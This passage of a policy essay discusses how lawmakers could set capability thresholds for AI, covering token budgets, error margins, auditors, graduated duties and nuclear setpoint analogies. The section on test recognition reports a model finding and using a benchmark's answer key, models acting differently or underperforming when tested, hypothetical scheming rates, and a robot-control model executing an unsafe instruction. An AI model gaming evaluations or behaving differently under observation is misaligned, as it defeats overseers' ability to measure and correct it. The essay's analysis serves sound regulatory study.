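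The limit on computing power during the test, usually set in tokens, has become especially important. Extra tokens used to make little difference because models got stuck. But AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that since November 2025 leading models have productively used 10 to 50 times the usual limit in cyber tests, and have solved some tasks for the first time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a fixed limit can increasingly understate ability as models advance.

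The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to improve. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's results, the length of task that models could complete doubled every 40 to 50 days with a limit of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days under a tighter limit.

A token limit also caps how much the simulated attacker can spend. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $25 and 50 million cost $500. A test with the smaller limit shows what a criminal could achieve with $25. A law could require results at several limits and apply the threshold to the result at the budget a plausible attacker could afford. Stelling and colleagues criticised one developer for listing its elicitation methods without linking them to the effort attackers might make.

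AISI considers current elicitation methods inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks, so legislators cannot prescribe one method for every test. They can, however, require testers to state their test conditions. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

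### Models that recognise a test

Some models recognise when they are being tested, which can distort the result of even a careful test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several developer-reported cases. In a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations.

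The main danger for a regulator is a model that behaves better in tests than in use, or that performs below its ability when tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical limit of 10 percent on how often a model may scheme against its users or developers. A model that schemes in 5 percent of tests appears to comply, but if test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, its rate in use is 25 percent. Running more tests under the same conditions would not reveal the difference.

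The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior depends on whether it recognizes a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But in one episode the model suspected a test, noted that refusing might be the correct answer, and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some experiments in which adding or removing such suspicions changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which doing so had little or no effect on models' answers.

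Lowering the passing score would not solve this problem, because nobody knows how much test recognition distorts the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A law could instead require testers to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour under conditions close to ordinary use, and to investigate any large difference.

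### Where to put the line

When testers know roughly how much a test understates ability, they can correct for it. Suppose a duty should apply to any model that can truly solve at least half of 100 hacking tasks, but testing brings out only 80 percent of true ability. A model that can truly solve 55 percent then scores 0.8 × 55 = 44 on average. Its score also varies by chance. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, the standard deviation is

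√(100 × 0.44 × 0.56) ≈ 4.96 points.

A line at 50 is (50 − 44) ÷ 4.96 ≈ 1.21 standard deviations above the model's average. In a normal distribution, about 89 percent of scores fall below that point, so the test misses this dangerous model about 89 percent of the time. A line at 40 is 0.81 standard deviations below the average, and the test misses the model about 21 percent of the time.

With the lower threshold, the duty also covers more models that should be exempt. A model with a true solve rate of 45 percent scores 36 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8.

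| Line | Misses the 55% model | Wrongly catches the 45% model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 21% | 20% |

Moving the line from 50 to 40 therefore prevents 0.887 − 0.210 = 0.677 misses for each dangerous model and adds 0.202 − 0.002 = 0.200 false alarms for each harmless one. If the two models are equally likely, the lower line is better when

0.677 × cost of a miss > 0.200 × cost of a false alarm,

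which means once a miss costs more than about 0.3 false alarms. If harmless models are nine times as common, the figure rises to about 2.7. (Counting only whole-number scores changes the percentages by about three points at most.)

Adding tasks to the test reduces chance variation but does not solve the elicitation problem. With 400 tasks, both error rates fall to about 5 percent if the line is at 40 percent, but a line at 50 percent misses the dangerous model 99 percent of the time. If better elicitation brought out 95 percent of true ability, a line at 50 percent on the original 100 tasks would miss the dangerous model only 33 percent of the time and wrongly catch the other model 7 percent of the time.

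In practice nobody knows the 80 percent figure exactly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes using the cautious end of the plausible range. In its illustration, a laboratory only partly discloses which tools its model can use, so the estimate of the model's autonomy runs from 0.55 to 0.85, and the laboratory must meet the requirements for 0.85. In the hacking example, if testing might bring out 70 to 95 percent of the model's true ability, the regulator would put the line at 0.70 × 50 = 35. A developer that could prove its testing brought out 95 percent would get a line at 47.5, so it would be rewarded for testing well, whereas a fixed line would reward it for testing badly.

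Developers also need time to respond. If scores rise by three points a month and stronger security takes four months to install, the work has to start when the model is still 12 points below the score that requires it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the same idea to a hypothetical government-run project and recommends a "significant buffer" between the abilities that staff must report and those that would halt development.

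### Who tests, and when

The developer can test earliest and knows the model best, but it saves money if the score stays below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent auditors with deep access to confidential information. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a law passed now would have to rely on the company's word on some points.

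Government staff could run the tests instead. The European Commission has this power under the AI Act and has drafted a procedure for using it. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the procedure for providing "much-needed legal certainty". The Commission would still need enough skilled testers to use the power often.

A law also has to specify when models must be tested. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records the timing of an evaluation separately from what triggers an assessment and who performs the evaluation. A law could easily specify one of these and omit another. A test just before release comes too late for risks from a company's internal use of the model. Regulators can use training compute to identify which models need testing before anyone has measured their abilities.

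Hastings-Woodhouse suggests testing models at regular intervals, whenever a listed ability appears, and whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. She reports that in 2025 this factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. OpenAI would then have to test about every 2.6 months, Anthropic every 5 and Google DeepMind every 7.

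A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

### A fixed score or "cannot rule out"

If a fixed test score triggers the duty, a developer knows in advance when the duty will apply, and a court can check whether the score was reached. But a company can aim to score just below the threshold, and the threshold keeps its legal force even after the test has stopped measuring the danger.

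The alternative is to make the developer show that the ability is absent. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not show this for Claude Opus 4. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces a similar idea, "affirmative safety", to nuclear regulation. Under affirmative safety, the developer must demonstrate that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

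No test rules out an ability completely, so the law would have to say how much confidence it requires. Suppose it requires 95 percent in the hacking example. A model with a true ability of exactly 50 percent scores 40 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and scores below about 32 percent only 5 percent of the time. A developer would therefore escape the duty only if its model scored below 32 percent. This rule would miss the 55 percent model less than 1 percent of the time, but it would wrongly catch the 45 percent model 80 percent of the time. With 400 tasks, the cutoff would rise to about 36 percent, and the rule would wrongly catch the 45 percent model about half the time.

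This standard encourages developers to gather better evidence, but it becomes very broad once models are too capable for the quick tests to rule out the ability. If no developer can rule it out by other means, the duty applies to every leading model. That may be sensible when the duty is to improve security, but it is a weak basis for a ban, which would punish companies for a shortage of good tests.

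A law could combine the approaches by using a cheap test to clear the clearly weak models and requiring more evidence about the rest. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's framework that works this way. If preliminary tests "cannot rule out" dangerous proficiency, the company tests in more depth.

### Automatic duties and official discretion

Once the evidence meets the standard, the duty can begin automatically, or an official can decide whether to impose it. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a rule is appealing because people choose the level when they are calm rather than during a panic.

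Automatic duties take effect quickly and leave less room for lobbying, but any mistake in the test carries over into how the law is applied. An exchange that halts trading automatically can tolerate this because it knows prices exactly and halts are usually short. AI test scores are much less certain, and blocking a model could cost a company billions. If an official decides instead, they could take account of a faulty test or of evidence that older models have the same capability, but they could also delay for months, favour a friendly company or give in to pressure.

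Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify a regulator, who could have the power to veto the next step. This suggests that light, reversible duties should begin automatically, while an official decides on drastic ones by a deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require a named person to answer for each decision, and would want proof that the power to stop a system works, because they consider it only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

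### Graduated duties

The cost of a false alarm depends on the duty, so it makes little sense to use the same line for every duty. Suppose a needless notice to the regulator costs a company $100,000 and a needless halt costs $1 billion. With the break-even figure of 0.3, the lower line is worthwhile for notices if a missed notice does more than $30,000 of harm, and for halts if a missed halt does more than $300 million of harm.

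Many industries already use two thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A law on AI could have more steps. With the hacking test, they might be:

| Duty | Trigger | How it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | Score of 32 | Automatically |
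| Test further, with more effort and an outside evaluator | Score of 32 | Automatically |
| Secure the model against theft | Score of 40 | Automatically |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Score of 50, or further tests confirm the ability | Automatically, with a quick appeal |
| Stop release, internal use or training | Safeguards do not contain the danger | An official's decision |

Once a model scores 32, the test can no longer rule out the ability with 95 percent confidence. A model exactly at the legal threshold would score 40 on average. A model that scores 50 has solved half the tasks even without full elicitation, and its true ability is probably nearer 62 percent.

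Security comes before restricted access because a thief can take a model while only its developer is using it. The duties also have to be cumulative. If a model's score jumps from 25 to 55 between tests, its developer should owe the first four duties at once. Otherwise, the developer could delay them by testing rarely. Limits on AI research could also begin at a set score, though a regulator would need a different test.

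The last step, stopping a model, should depend on the model's safeguards as well as its abilities. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. The official making the decision would therefore also need tests of the safeguards.

### How nuclear regulators set a margin

American nuclear regulation already combines early margins, automatic action and duties that depend on how serious the failure is. Under *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), a reactor's licence must set safety limits on important measurements to protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. An operator that exceeds a limit must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigate the cause and wait for permission to restart. Automatic devices must act early enough to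 correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. For some lesser failures, the operator can follow an approved remedy and keep the reactor running.

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains how large the early margin should be. Operators estimate a range for random instrument error that covers 95 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. They add non-random errors separately because those do not cancel out. Operators without enough data must use a cautious bound and document their reasons. The hacking example uses much the same logic. The line drops from 50 to 40 to allow for weak elicitation, which always lowers the score, and from 40 to 32 to allow for chance.

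Small assumptions can greatly change the margin. Suppose an instrument may drift by 0.25 percent every six months and goes two years between calibrations. The total drift is 4 × 0.25 = 1 percent if every drift is in the same direction, but √4 × 0.25 = 0.5 percent if the drifts are independent. The NRC and the industry debated which method to use. Margins that were too small had caused operational problems and may have let some plants run outside their permitted values.

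The comparison fails partly because engineers know fairly well how the temperature or pressure in a reactor relates to damage, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how loosely an AI test score can relate to what people achieve. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, while a pressure gauge reads the same whether or not someone is calibrating it. Frontier Model Forum similarly points out that aviation regulators base limits on long records and well-understood failures, which AI lacks.

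*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that, unlike aviation software, AI may gain unforeseen abilities and pose risks while still in development. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, whereas shutting down a reactor stops the reaction. An AI rule therefore has to take effect earlier than a reactor's safety system does, and rely on worse measurements.

### Keeping the rule up to date

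Once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved an operator's method for calculating instrument settings, the operator can use it to revise the settings without a licence amendment. Similarly, an AI law could specify the dangerous capability and how often a test may fail to detect it, and let an agency replace the test and recalculate the threshold.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that giving a regulator the power to update such triggers may also be difficult. Companies want time to prepare for a rule, but the technology may change before the rule takes effect. Bertuzzi sees the same tension between adaptability and legal predictability in the EU's compute threshold.

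The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) proposes "automatability triggers" to address the burden of regulating too early. A regulation would take effect only when AI tools can automate compliance with it. That could spare companies a great deal of paperwork, but a dangerous ability might emerge before the compliance tools do, so the idea suits reporting duties better than security duties.

Companies can change thresholds much faster than legislatures can, as Anthropic's repeated revisions show, but they can use that freedom to move a threshold because it is inconvenient as well as to fix a bad one. An agency that changes a test could make the change easier to judge by running several older models through both the old and new versions. If a model that reached the threshold on the old test no longer does on the new one, the agency has loosened the rule and should have to explain why.

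The law could also make a test expire once leading models score above, say, 90 percent. Until the agency approved a replacement, developers would have to show by other evidence that their models lacked the dangerous ability. This heavier burden of proof would give companies a reason to help build harder tests.
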